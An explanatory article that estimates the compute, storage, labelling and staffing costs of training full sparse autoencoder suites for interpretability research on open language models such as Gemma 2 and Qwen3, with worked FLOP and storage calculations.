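# What It Costs to Train Sparse Autoencoders at Scale Outside Frontier Labs

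## What a sparse autoencoder suite contains and what has to be paid for

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Each SAE covers one place inside one model. A modern language model has about a hundred such places, and the groups that have covered all of them have mostly been well-funded laboratories such as Google DeepMind. Training a single SAE is cheap. The expense of a complete set comes from training many of them and from supporting work that is easy to leave out of a budget.

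### Activations and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation. The length of this list, d, depends on the model. It is 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information to the next layer. Researchers can therefore read activations at three natural sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

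The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. Neurons are active for many unrelated concepts, not for one each as researchers once hoped, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the blog post that announced the lab's first SAE suite. SAEs are based on the assumption that a model stores concepts as directions in the space of activations and uses only a few of them at a time. In the post's example, a model draws on the concept of relativity when it answers a question about Einstein but probably doesn't when it writes about omelettes.

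An SAE looks for those directions with two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation of length d. The encoder turns it into M numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder uses the nonzero ones to build x̂, an approximation of x. Each of the M hidden units is called a latent (many papers say "feature"), and its column in W_dec is its direction. M is the dictionary width, and M divided by d is the expansion factor. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between x and x̂, while another mechanism keeps L0, the average number of latents active per token, low.

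Most recent suites use one of two such devices. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, brought the TopK SAE to language models. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced the JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and values below it become zero. The JumpReLU loss includes a penalty for each active latent.

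An SAE has roughly 2 × d × M parameters, where d is the width of the model's activations and M is the number of latents. A dictionary of 65,536 latents for Qwen3-8B has an expansion factor of 16 and about 537 million parameters. One such dictionary for each of the model's 36 layers brings the total to about 19 billion, more than twice as many parameters as the model has. According to *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), researchers list the compute SAEs require among the method's open problems, partly because the dictionaries can be larger than the model.

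### From a model to a published suite

Estimates of computing cost use two units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, and cloud providers bill by it. By the standard rule, pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from raw text, takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes forward through the network, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A model of one billion parameters trained on ten billion tokens needs about 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. On a chip that peaks at 10^15 FLOPs per second and achieves 40% of that peak (its utilisation), the run takes about 42 GPU-hours.

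An SAE project begins with a choice of model and text. Public text costs almost nothing, but it may not be the right text. Google DeepMind drew on the same distribution as the pretraining data of its Gemma 1 models, and the Qwen Team at Alibaba sampled its in-house data. Outsiders usually have to use a public approximation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran Google DeepMind's dictionaries of 131,000 latents over ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public corpus, and about 15% of the latents in each layer never became active. The share was 1% on a version of the Pile, another public corpus that more closely matches the training data. This comparison tested finished dictionaries, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of training on the wrong text.

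The next step is harvesting, in which the language model runs over the text while software records its activations. This requires only forward passes, which take about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, and one pass can serve every site in the model. The activations are awkward to store because they are much larger than the text. A token of text takes up a few bytes, while one Qwen3-8B activation from a single site in a single layer takes up 16 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations for its first suite. A group without that much disk space can generate activations as training needs them and discard them after use.

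The activations then need shuffling, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other and an SAE trained on them in order may learn patterns that come only from the order. Anthropic's first method, described in *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), split the shuffle into parallel jobs that each had to read the entire dataset, which took days with 100 terabytes of activations. Its engineers switched to shuffling in passes. In each pass, a job reads only its own share of the data, shuffles it in memory and writes it to a hundred smaller files, so three passes can handle a petabyte. It isn't clear that everyone needs such a thorough shuffle. In *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on Google DeepMind's suite, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe shuffling activations only within buckets of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would add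 little, but did not check systematically.

Training requires computation and enough memory on the chips to hold the dictionary and the optimiser's records for every parameter. A less obvious requirement is disk bandwidth. An SAE is so shallow that it processes activations very quickly, and Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than one gibibyte per second from disk to keep a single training run on Gemma 2 9B busy. They built shared servers so that several runs could use the same read. Some computation can also be wasted on dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as latents that have not been active for ten million tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, while 7% died in their largest dictionary with countermeasures.

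Hardly anyone trains just one sparse autoencoder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that, for a given method and width, a sparser autoencoder (one with a lower L0) normally reconstructs activations less accurately. Nobody knows in advance which trade-off a later user will want, so suites offer several. Other settings need a search as well, but there are ways to reduce it. Gao and colleagues tuned learning rates on small dictionaries and extrapolated to large ones. Google DeepMind's team rescaled all activations to a common size, which let them reuse settings across layers.

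Evaluating one dictionary takes little compute, but evaluating a whole suite takes much more. The usual test replaces the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the language model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues did this on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Testing 2,000 SAEs this way takes forward passes over about four billion tokens, as many as they used to train one of their narrowest dictionaries. The harder problem is that researchers disagree about what a good score is. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary scored 98.2% on one common measure of fidelity when inserted into GPT-4, but by another measure, GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

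After a dictionary is trained, someone still has to find out what each latent responds to, and people cannot do this by hand for millions of latents. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, collects passages on which a latent is active, has a language model describe what they share, and then scores the description by whether a model can use it to predict where the latent will be active. They put the cost of the descriptions alone at $200 per million latents, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B. EleutherAI earlier estimated $1,300 for 1.5 million latents of the small model GPT-2, compared with about $200,000 using previous methods. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), however, labelling just 540 latents cost about $50, of which $45 was for scoring. A suite of 30 million latents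 would cost $6,000 to describe at the first of these rates, and $2.8 million to describe and score at the last. Labelling can therefore be a negligible cost or the largest one in the project, depending on how many latents a group wants to check and which model it uses.

The last expense is hosting. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* landing page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, links to nine repositories of weights and to a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a site where visitors can browse latents. The suite has hundreds of billions of parameters, and every 250 billion take up a terabyte at 32-bit precision.

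All of these steps take staff time, which is the hardest cost to estimate. In June 2024, Anthropic had 18 people on its interpretability team and wanted at least five more senior engineers. Anthropic had every reason to stress the need for engineers in its recruitment post, but the problems the post describes are real, and a small group would face most of them with fewer people.

### What "comprehensive" means

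Lieberum and colleagues call Gemma Scope a comprehensive suite. The word becomes useful once it stands for a number, and the number of SAEs in a suite is roughly

layers × sites × widths × sparsity levels.

Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so three sites per layer and two widths (about 16,000 and 131,000 latents) give 252 combinations. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which gives 156 combinations with the same three sites and widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. These 408 combinations account for nearly all of the "more than 400" SAEs in the main release. The team trained each combination at several levels of sparsity, so the release contains over 2,000 sets of weights, or about five per combination. Counting each combination once, the SAEs have more than 30 million latents in total, though the team expects that many overlap. The team trained each of the narrowest SAEs on four billion tokens, each of the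 widest on 16 billion and each of the rest on eight billion.

The release also includes some dictionaries outside the grid. Six of them, with about a million latents each, cover selected layers of the two models and hold around a fifth of all the latents. The release also has a set of transcoders for the 2B model. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing its own input. The team covered only three layers of Gemma 2 27B, the largest model in the family, at one site and one width. Although Google DeepMind used, by its own account, over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3, it stopped well short of full coverage of its biggest open model in 2024.

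The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, but only at the residual stream. For Qwen3-8B it offers one width and two sparsity levels, which makes 72 SAEs. The suite for Gemma 2 9B also covers every layer, and the same multiplication gives about 1,260.

A quoted cost for "training an SAE" may therefore refer to any of three different purchases. Google DeepMind trained the sweep in the table below at a single layer to study the effect of width. The figure of five sparsity levels is the average across the release.

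| | Layers | Sites | Widths | Sparsity levels | SAEs to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-layer sweep (Gemma 2 9B, layer 20) | 1 | 1 | 6 | about 5 | about 30 |
| Full suite (Gemma 2 9B) | 42 | 3 | 2 | about 5 | about 1,260 |

Counting runs can also mislead, because a single SAE can be very large. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on one layer of GPT-4, had 16 million latents and used 40 billion tokens. The amount of computation is roughly proportional to latents multiplied by tokens, and by that measure this run was about 600 times the size of a 131,000-latent run in Gemma Scope.

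Lieberum and colleagues think that more ambitious work needs a dictionary for every layer. Their main example is circuit analysis, in which a researcher traces how latents in early layers give rise to latents in later ones and finally to the model's answer. A layer without a dictionary leaves a gap in the trace. They suggest that circuit analysis may be the only way to explain, for instance, what happens inside a model while it reasons step by step.

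Plenty of work uses much less. The same report acknowledges that studies of more modern models, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on Claude 3 Sonnet, had normally used one layer's residual stream. Steering, where a researcher turns a latent up or down to change the model's behaviour, sometimes needs only one latent. In a case study from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model kept switching to Chinese while answering in English, and suppressing a single Chinese-language latent stopped it. The researcher has to find the right layer first, but a few dictionaries at different depths may well be enough for that.

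However, the popularity of single-layer studies is weak evidence that one layer is enough, because some of the researchers presumably wanted to study more. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, describes cost as a major barrier to using SAEs and a reason researchers may limit them to some layers or models.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the report on Google DeepMind's successor suite, point out that even SAEs at every site may give an incomplete picture if each layer's are trained separately, because a model can spread one feature across several layers. They added SAEs and transcoders that span several layers. The number of parameters in these grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the arithmetic unless special software exploits the sparsity.

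## Training compute, and its size relative to pretraining

A short formula gives the training compute for an SAE that covers a single site. One wide dictionary for Gemma 2 9B took about a ten-thousandth of the compute Google used to pretrain the model, while the whole Gemma Scope suite took about a seventh. The formula accounts for both figures. It also gives a partial answer to the open question of whether dictionaries need relatively more compute as language models grow.

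### One dictionary

The pretraining rule of 6 × parameters × tokens holds for any network that uses every parameter on every token. Training an SAE, with its 2dM parameters, on T tokens therefore takes about

6 × 2dM × T = 12dMT FLOPs.

In the forward pass, the encoder and the decoder each use 2dM operations per token. The backward pass accounts for the other 8dM.

The conventional figure of 12dM operations per token is a slight overestimate even for dense training, in which the chip multiplies every latent by its direction although nearly all the latents are zero. The language model that feeds the SAE's encoder stays fixed, so training can skip the error signal that a backward pass would normally send from the encoder to the model, and 10dM operations per token would be enough. Sparse kernels, which are programs that skip the zeros, can avoid many more operations.

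One of Gemma Scope's 131,072-latent dictionaries for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, where d is 3,584, has 0.94 billion parameters. Training it takes 5.6 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, or 4.5 × 10^19 over its eight billion tokens. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on the language models, the 9B model has 9.24 billion parameters, including its vocabulary embeddings, and was pretrained on eight trillion tokens. That comes to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOPs. The dictionary took about 0.01% as much compute because it has about a tenth of the model's parameters and was trained on a thousandth as many tokens.

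A timing in the Gemma Scope report gives a rough check on the formula. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of this width on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, and reported 50.8% utilisation. The formula gives 2.3 × 10^13 FLOPs per batch, or 6.4 × 10^13 per second for each chip. At 50.8% utilisation, that implies a peak of about 1.26 × 10^14 per second, close to the 1.23 × 10^14 in Google's specification. But researchers calculate utilisation from an assumed number of operations, so the match shows that the team counted in the same way, not that the chips performed 12dM operations per token. The timing does not depend on that count, and at that speed one dictionary takes about a day on the eight chips.

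### When running the language model costs more than training the dictionary

Harvesting adds about 2N FLOPs per token for a language model with N parameters. This estimate and the 6N estimate for training are still standard. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses both to add up the compute for successive training stages of Qwen3 models. For harvesting, N can exclude the embeddings, because they are used only to look up tokens and to compute the final predictions, which harvesting doesn't need. Gemma 2 9B has 8.32 billion parameters without embeddings, so harvesting takes 1.7 × 10^10 FLOPs per token.

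That is three times the compute needed to train the 131,072-latent dictionary. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the narrowest width in Gemma Scope, the ratio is about 24 to one. A group that trains only one dictionary spends most of its compute running the language model. It can use less by stopping the forward pass at the layer it wants to read. Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is the twenty-first of 42, so stopping there halves the compute for harvesting, though harvesting still takes more than training the dictionary.

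The balance changes when several dictionaries learn from the same forward pass. Harvesting and training cost the same when the number of dictionaries is

N / 6dM,

which is about three for the wider dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B and 24 for the narrower ones. With one wide dictionary at each of the model's 126 sites, harvesting accounts for only 2% of the total. With five sparsity levels at each site, it falls below half a percent.

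The grid for Gemma 2 9B contains about 1,260 SAEs, half of them trained on four billion tokens and half on eight billion. If each run used its own full forward passes to harvest activations, the language model would have to process 7.6 trillion tokens, almost as many as in its pretraining. This would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, four times as much as training the SAEs. Stopping each pass at the layer being harvested would roughly halve that. Sharing activations across runs avoids much of this compute, but it requires either enough disk space to store them or enough memory to train many SAEs at once.

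Gemma Scope's partial coverage of Gemma 2 27B falls between these cases. Training the 15 SAEs (assuming five sparsity levels at each of the three layers) takes 1.1 × 10^11 FLOPs per token and a forward pass takes 5.2 × 10^10, so harvesting activations accounts for about a third of the compute.

### Adding up Gemma Scope

The Gemma Scope report lists the widths, sites, layers and token counts of everything the team trained, which is enough to calculate the total training compute. The attention activations differ in length from the residual stream because the team read them before the block's final linear step, where the outputs of all the attention heads are concatenated. Their length is the number of heads times the size of each head, which is 2,048 for Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 2,304 and 3,584 for the residual stream. A printout of the 9B model's layers in Google's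 developer guide, *Gemma explained*, confirms the 4,096 figure.

The table applies 12dMT to each part of the release. The last column assumes five sparsity levels for each part, the release's average, though some parts may have more or fewer.

| Part of the suite | Dictionaries per sparsity level | FLOPs per sparsity level | FLOPs for five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, every layer, three sites, two widths | 252 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
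| Gemma 2 2B, every layer, three sites, two widths | 156 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 6.1 × 10^21 |
| Million-latent dictionaries, three layers of each model | 6 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Other widths, one layer of each model | 8 | 5.1 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^21 |
| Gemma 2 27B, three layers | 3 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 8.7 × 10^20 |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, three layers | 6 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 7.2 × 10^20 |
| Transcoders for Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 4.7 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
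| Total | 457 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 |

The eight chips from the timing above would need 3.7 years to do this much arithmetic at the same speed.

The six dictionaries with a million latents each account for 30% of the compute, while the 204 narrowest SAEs in the two grids, nearly half of the dictionaries, account for only 4%. Covering every site therefore takes relatively little compute if the dictionaries are narrow. Training one 16,384-latent dictionary at each of Gemma 2 9B's 126 sites, at a single sparsity level, takes 3.7 × 10^20 FLOPs, and harvesting the activations takes another 0.7 × 10^20. Together that is about 0.1% of the model's pretraining compute, or roughly 300 GPU-hours on a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOPs per second and 40% utilisation.

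That figure is probably too low, because narrow dictionaries make it harder to use a chip fully. Lieberum and colleagues found that, as SAEs get smaller, moving activations onto the chip starts to take longer than the training step. Even so, a group with a few GPUs could manage several times 300 hours. It may still find dictionaries of this width too narrow for its research.

### Reconciling the two published figures

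Google DeepMind has published two figures for the compute used to train the suite. One is over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The other, from a blog post by Lieberum and colleagues, is about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. Both amount to nearly the same number of FLOPs.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 174.6 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Using the same factor of six, the paper gives a total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs. The figure for Gemma 2 9B is 4.4 × 10^23, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10^22, or 21% of GPT-3's compute, which is consistent with "over 20%".

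The sum in the table is slightly lower. Harvesting adds about 0.1 × 10^22 if each model processed its tokens only once, which brings the total to 6.1 × 10^22, or 19% of GPT-3's compute and 14% of Gemma 2 9B's. The shortfall of 5% to 10% is as small as can be expected from an estimate of this kind. It could come from sparsity levels that average slightly more than five, from preliminary runs or from a different way of counting. The GPT-3 paper, for instance, leaves out the attention operation itself, which it estimates is usually less than 10% of the total for the models it covers.

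The published figures seem to leave little room for discarded experiments. Lieberum and colleagues mention tuning one setting with sweeps across several layers and sites, and a project of this size must have had other false starts. Either these took little compute, perhaps because the team ran them on narrow dictionaries, or the published figures leave some of them out. A group planning its own suite should plan for more compute than the final runs need.

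The blog post's comparison with Gemma 2 9B excludes the compute for generating "distillation labels". Google trained the 9B model by distillation, which means it learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gave for each next token. *Gemma explained* identifies the larger model as Gemma 2 27B. Running a model of 27.2 billion parameters over eight trillion tokens takes about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOPs, about as much as training the 9B model on them. Counting the labels as part of the 9B model's training would lower the 15% to about 7.5%.

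The 15% figure also compares the compute used to train SAEs for several models with the pretraining compute of one. The SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B took about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 10% of that model's pretraining compute. The SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 2 2B took about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, nearly half of the 3.1 × 10^22 FLOPs Google used to pretrain the model on only two trillion tokens.

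### What the percentage depends on

The contrast between the two models has a simple explanation. Pretraining and dense SAE training both take 6 × parameters × tokens, so the suite's share of pretraining compute is

(SAE parameters / model parameters) × (SAE tokens / pretraining tokens).

Here the SAE parameters are the total for the whole suite, and the SAE tokens are the number each dictionary trains on. If one pass serves every dictionary, harvesting activations adds only a third of the token ratio, or about 0.03% of pretraining compute for Gemma 2 9B.

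The ratio of parameters depends on less than it seems to. Suppose that a model has L layers, that the suite covers s sites in each layer, and that r is the number of SAEs at each site, counting all widths and sparsity levels. Let E be the expansion factor, so that M = E × d. The suite then has

L × s × r × 2dM = 2EsrLd²

parameters. The language model's size follows a similar pattern, because the main weight matrices in a layer have dimensions that are multiples of d. Its parameters, leaving out the embeddings, number about cLd², where c describes the shape of a layer. In the textbook design, attention has four matrices of size d × d and the MLP has two of size d × 4d, so c is 12. Dividing one count by the other, L and d² cancel:

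share of pretraining = (2Esr / c) × (SAE tokens / pretraining tokens).

The formula no longer depends on the size of the model, only on choices about the suite, the shape of the model's layers and the ratio of tokens.

For the 131,072-latent dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, E is 36.6, s is 3, r is 5 and the token ratio is one to a thousand. The dimensions in *Gemma 2* give a c of 15.4. The formula then gives a share of 7.1%, while adding up the individual dictionaries gives 6.7%. The difference comes from the embeddings, which the formula leaves out, and from the slightly longer activations at the attention site. Embeddings matter more in small models, and make up 23% of the parameters in Gemma 2 2B.

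The constant c also varies. It is 14.7 for Gemma 2 2B, close to the 9B model's value, but 26.7 for Gemma 2 27B. The 27B model's MLP blocks are twice as wide relative to d as those in the other two models, and an SAE's size doesn't depend on the MLP's internal width. The same suite design therefore takes less compute relative to pretraining on the 27B model.

The next table applies one design to all three models: an expansion factor of 36.6, three sites per layer, one width, five sparsity levels and eight billion tokens. It compares the compute needed to train the autoencoders with each model's full pretraining compute, including the embeddings. Google DeepMind didn't train this suite for the 2B or the 27B model.

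| Model | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOPs | Suite FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 0.7 × 10^22 | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | 4.4 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 2% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute used to train the SAE suite rises by a factor of seven, while its share relative to pretraining compute falls by a factor of ten. Most of that fall occurs because the larger models were pretrained on more tokens.

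Longer pretraining lowers the percentage further. Google trained Gemma 3 12B on 12 trillion tokens and Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B on 36 trillion, which took an estimated 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs according to *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data. That is nearly three times GPT-3's training compute, so Gemma Scope's total, about a fifth of GPT-3's, would be 7% of Qwen3-4B's. If Google had pretrained Gemma 2 9B on 36 trillion tokens, the suite in the table would have taken 1.4% of the model's pretraining compute instead of 6%.

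However, it would not have been any cheaper. The percentage is useful to a laboratory deciding how much to add to the budget of a model it has already paid for. An independent group downloads the model for free but pays for the whole suite, so it needs to know the number of FLOPs. A suite that takes 2% of pretraining compute can cost far more than such a group can afford.

Google DeepMind's second suite, for Gemma 3, fits the pattern only loosely because its reported size is ambiguous. Google DeepMind (2025) says that producing it involved training over one trillion parameters. If each autoencoder was trained on eight billion tokens, as most in the first suite were, training a trillion parameters would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, or about 1.5% of the compute used to pretrain the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models combined. But the trillion may not include every sparsity level. The first suite had about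 220 billion parameters if each combination of model, site and width counts once, and about 1.1 trillion if every sparsity level counts. Google described that suite as having "hundreds of billions", which fits the smaller number better. If the trillion for the second suite also counts each combination once, the compute was at least twice as high, because McDougall and colleagues trained two or three sparsity levels for most combinations.

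### Whether the relative cost grows with the model

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list the expense of SAEs and related methods among the field's difficulties. They argue that because the dictionaries at a layer typically have more parameters than the layer itself, they will probably be expensive to train relative to the original model. They say it is unclear whether this relative cost grows more slowly or more quickly than the model. They add in a footnote that the true ratio is unknown because nobody has publicly applied the method to every set of activations in a model.

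Gemma Scope, cited in the footnote, is also incomplete in that sense, but it covers enough to test the reasoning. The premise about parameters is right, since an average layer of Gemma 2 9B has about 200 million parameters and the layer's three wide dictionaries have almost three billion, or 15 times as many. The inference is weaker because it leaves out the number of tokens. Training 15 times the parameters on a thousandth of the tokens takes about 1.5% as much compute, so a suite requires a lot of compute relative to pretraining only when researchers repeat it for many sparsity levels, make it much wider or train it for much longer.

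If the expansion factor and the number of SAE tokens stay fixed, training a suite of SAEs usually takes a smaller share of pretraining compute as models grow. The suite's compute rises in proportion to the model's parameter count, while pretraining compute usually rises faster because larger models are trained on more tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates the best balance between model size and data for a given compute budget. One of its methods gives about 220 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters and 26.5 trillion for one with a trillion. Eight billion SAE tokens are 3.6% of the first amount and 0.03% of the second.

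The fixed expansion factor is the assumption most likely to fail. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and found that, at the same sparsity, larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and that their error falls more slowly as latents are added. A larger model has a larger d and would get more latents at a fixed factor anyway, so this doesn't directly prove that the expansion factor has to rise. But the factor was only held fixed for convenience. Nothing suggests that the number of concepts a model uses is proportional to the length of its activations, and a larger model has presumably learned more.

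It is possible to work out how much growth in width the budget could absorb. Suppose that a model's depth and d grow in proportion, so that each increases as the cube root of the number of parameters, N. Suppose also that the number of latents grows as N^a. A fixed expansion factor corresponds to a = 1/3. Wider dictionaries need more tokens as well, and Gao and colleagues found that the number required for convergence rose roughly as M^0.65 on GPT-4. The cost of a suite is proportional to L × d × M × tokens, and therefore grows as

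N^(2/3 + 1.65a).

At a fixed expansion factor, the compute needed to train the suite grows as N^1.22, slightly faster than the model's parameter count, N. Compute-optimal pretraining grows roughly as N², since both the parameters and the tokens increase, so the suite's share of pretraining compute falls as models get larger. The share would stay constant if the number of latents at each site grew as about N^0.8. For a model with ten times the parameters, the number of latents per site could therefore rise by a factor of 6.4 before the share began to increase, compared with a rise of 2.2 times at a fixed expansion factor.

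That leaves a fair amount of room, but only if larger models are pretrained on more tokens. Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, according to *UberWeb*. In such a family, pretraining compute grows only in proportion to N, so even at a fixed expansion factor, dictionaries take more compute relative to pretraining if wider ones need more tokens. The exponent of 0.65 may also be too low at large scales. Gao and colleagues note that the trend must eventually break, because each latent would otherwise receive almost no training signal.

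By the same arithmetic, a suite for Gemma 2 9B with three sites per layer, one sparsity level and eight billion tokens would take as much compute as pretraining the model if each site had about 10 million latents. If the tokens increase with width as Gao and colleagues found, about two million latents per site would be enough. Both widths are below the 16 million latents of Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary, although that dictionary covered a single layer. Researchers who want a nearly complete list of the concepts at every site could therefore use more compute on dictionaries than the developer used on pretraining. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that it may be more economical to build language models that are easier to take apart than to train a model and then decompose it separately.

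The formula also fails for dictionaries that span layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate decoder direction for each. In a model with 42 layers, the average latent needs 21.5 directions instead of one. Counting the encoder, a cross-layer transcoder has about 11 times as many parameters as a set of single-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. The number of layers therefore no longer cancels out of the ratio of training compute to pretraining compute, which rises with depth unless sparse kernels remove the extra arithmetic. Even with such kernels, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained dictionaries that cover four selected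 layers.

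## Storing activations or generating them again

A group that saves activations to disk can run the language model once and train every SAE on the result, but it needs disks large enough to hold the activations and fast enough to keep the chips busy. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma Scope. *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, generated activations during training and discarded them after use, as EleutherAI's training software also does. In the Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues argue that storing activations is far cheaper than generating them a second time. At public cloud prices, generating them again is cheaper for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, although a laboratory with its own disks can come close to the saving they describe.

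### How much space activations take

The disk space needed for a set of activations is

tokens × d × bytes per number × sites.

Text takes far less space to store than activations. *Llama Scope* counts 2 bytes for a token of text and 8,192 bytes for its activation at one site (4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision), which makes the activation 4,096 times as large. That ratio is somewhat high, because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens and Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000. With four bytes per token, the activation at just one of the model's 96 sites is still 2,048 times as large as the text.

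In Gemma Scope, each residual stream activation from Gemma 2 9B consists of 3,584 32-bit numbers, or 14,336 bytes. Eight billion of them take up 115 terabytes, or 104 tebibytes (TiB), close to the "about 100 TiB" that the paper reports for one site and layer. Saving all three sites in all 42 layers takes 1.9 megabytes per token.

For all sites of the 2B and 9B models, they give a total of about 17 pebibytes (PiB). The formula gives 18.4 PiB, probably because they started from the rounded figure of 100 TiB. Four smaller items add roughly 2 PiB:

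- the extra eight billion tokens for the dictionaries with a million latents
- the three layers of Gemma 2 27B
- the three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model
- the inputs for the transcoders

That brings the total to 20.4 PiB, in line with the 20 PiB that the team reports.

McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of activations for Gemma Scope 2, five times as much as for the first suite. They don't break the figure down, but the published dimensions of the five Gemma 3 models make it plausible. The suite uses activations from four sites in every layer, including the MLP inputs that transcoders need. Saving these for all five models takes 10 megabytes per token at 32-bit precision, half of it for the 27B model. At this rate, 110 petabytes would hold activations for about 11 billion tokens. Most dictionaries in the first suite were trained on eight billion tokens, and the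 second suite also needed activations from the chat versions of the models.

Lower precision and fewer tokens reduce the storage needed. Each activation in *Llama Scope* takes 8,192 bytes, so 2 TB holds about 240 million activations from one site, about 3% of the eight billion in Gemma Scope. Saving 240 million activations from each of Llama 3.1 8B's 96 sites would take almost 200 TB.

The number of tokens can affect storage needs more than the size of the model. Anthropic accumulated its 100 TB of activations while studying a model with a single layer and 512 neurons. Each activation took up only one kilobyte, but there were 100 billion of them. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a blog post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations for three billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Those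 activations took up about 33 TB after compression.

| Activations | Numbers in each | Bytes per number | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one layer | 512 | 2 | 100 billion | 100 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one site (example) | 4,096 | 2 | about 240 million | 2 TB |
| Gemma 2 9B, one site | 3,584 | 4 | 8 billion | 115 TB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | 7,168 | 2 | 3 billion | 43 TB (33 TB compressed) |

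### Reading activations fast enough

Disks also have to deliver activations as quickly as the SAE uses them. Training takes 12dM FLOPs per activation, so chips that perform F FLOPs per second get through F / 12dM activations in that time. Each activation takes up d × b bytes, where b is the number of bytes per number. The required reading speed is therefore

F × b / 12M bytes per second.

The activation length, d, cancels out, so the size of the language model doesn't affect whether reading speed becomes a problem. It becomes a problem when the chips are fast, the dictionary is narrow or the precision is high.

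Lieberum and colleagues reported that training a dictionary of 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations. That is 91,000 activations, or 1.2 GiB, per second, which agrees with their statement that one SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB/s. A dictionary of 16,384 latents would need eight times as much data per second if the chips performed as many operations per second, although the link that copies data onto the chips would probably become the limit first.

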